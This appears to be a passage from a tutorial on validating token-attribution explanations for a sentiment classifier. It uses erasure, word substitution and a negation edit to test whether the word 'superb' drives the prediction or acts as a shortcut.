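Erasure settles what overlap leaves open. Removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.52, compared with an average of about 0.02 for the other nine tokens, and keeping only "superb" preserves nearly all of the probability. The result therefore belongs in the third row of the table, for low overlap and passed erasure. To check that the drop isn't just a reaction to a broken sentence, the user can replace the word with others that keep the grammar intact. If "excellent" gives 0.92 and "dreadful" gives 0.05, the classifier is responding to the meaning of the word in that position.

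Removing one token at a time also distinguishes the two tokens that the overlap check treated alike. Removing "thin" raises the label's probability from 0.93 to 0.96, so the word had a small effect against the label. The full stop had no effect, since the probability stays at 0.93 without it.

The user can now say that the prediction depended on "superb". One more edit tests whether the classifier uses the word's context: "The plot is thin and the acting is far from superb ." If the probability falls to 0.10, the classifier took account of the negation. If it stays at 0.85, the classifier counts "superb" as praise regardless of context, and all three explainers correctly identified a word it uses as a shortcut.
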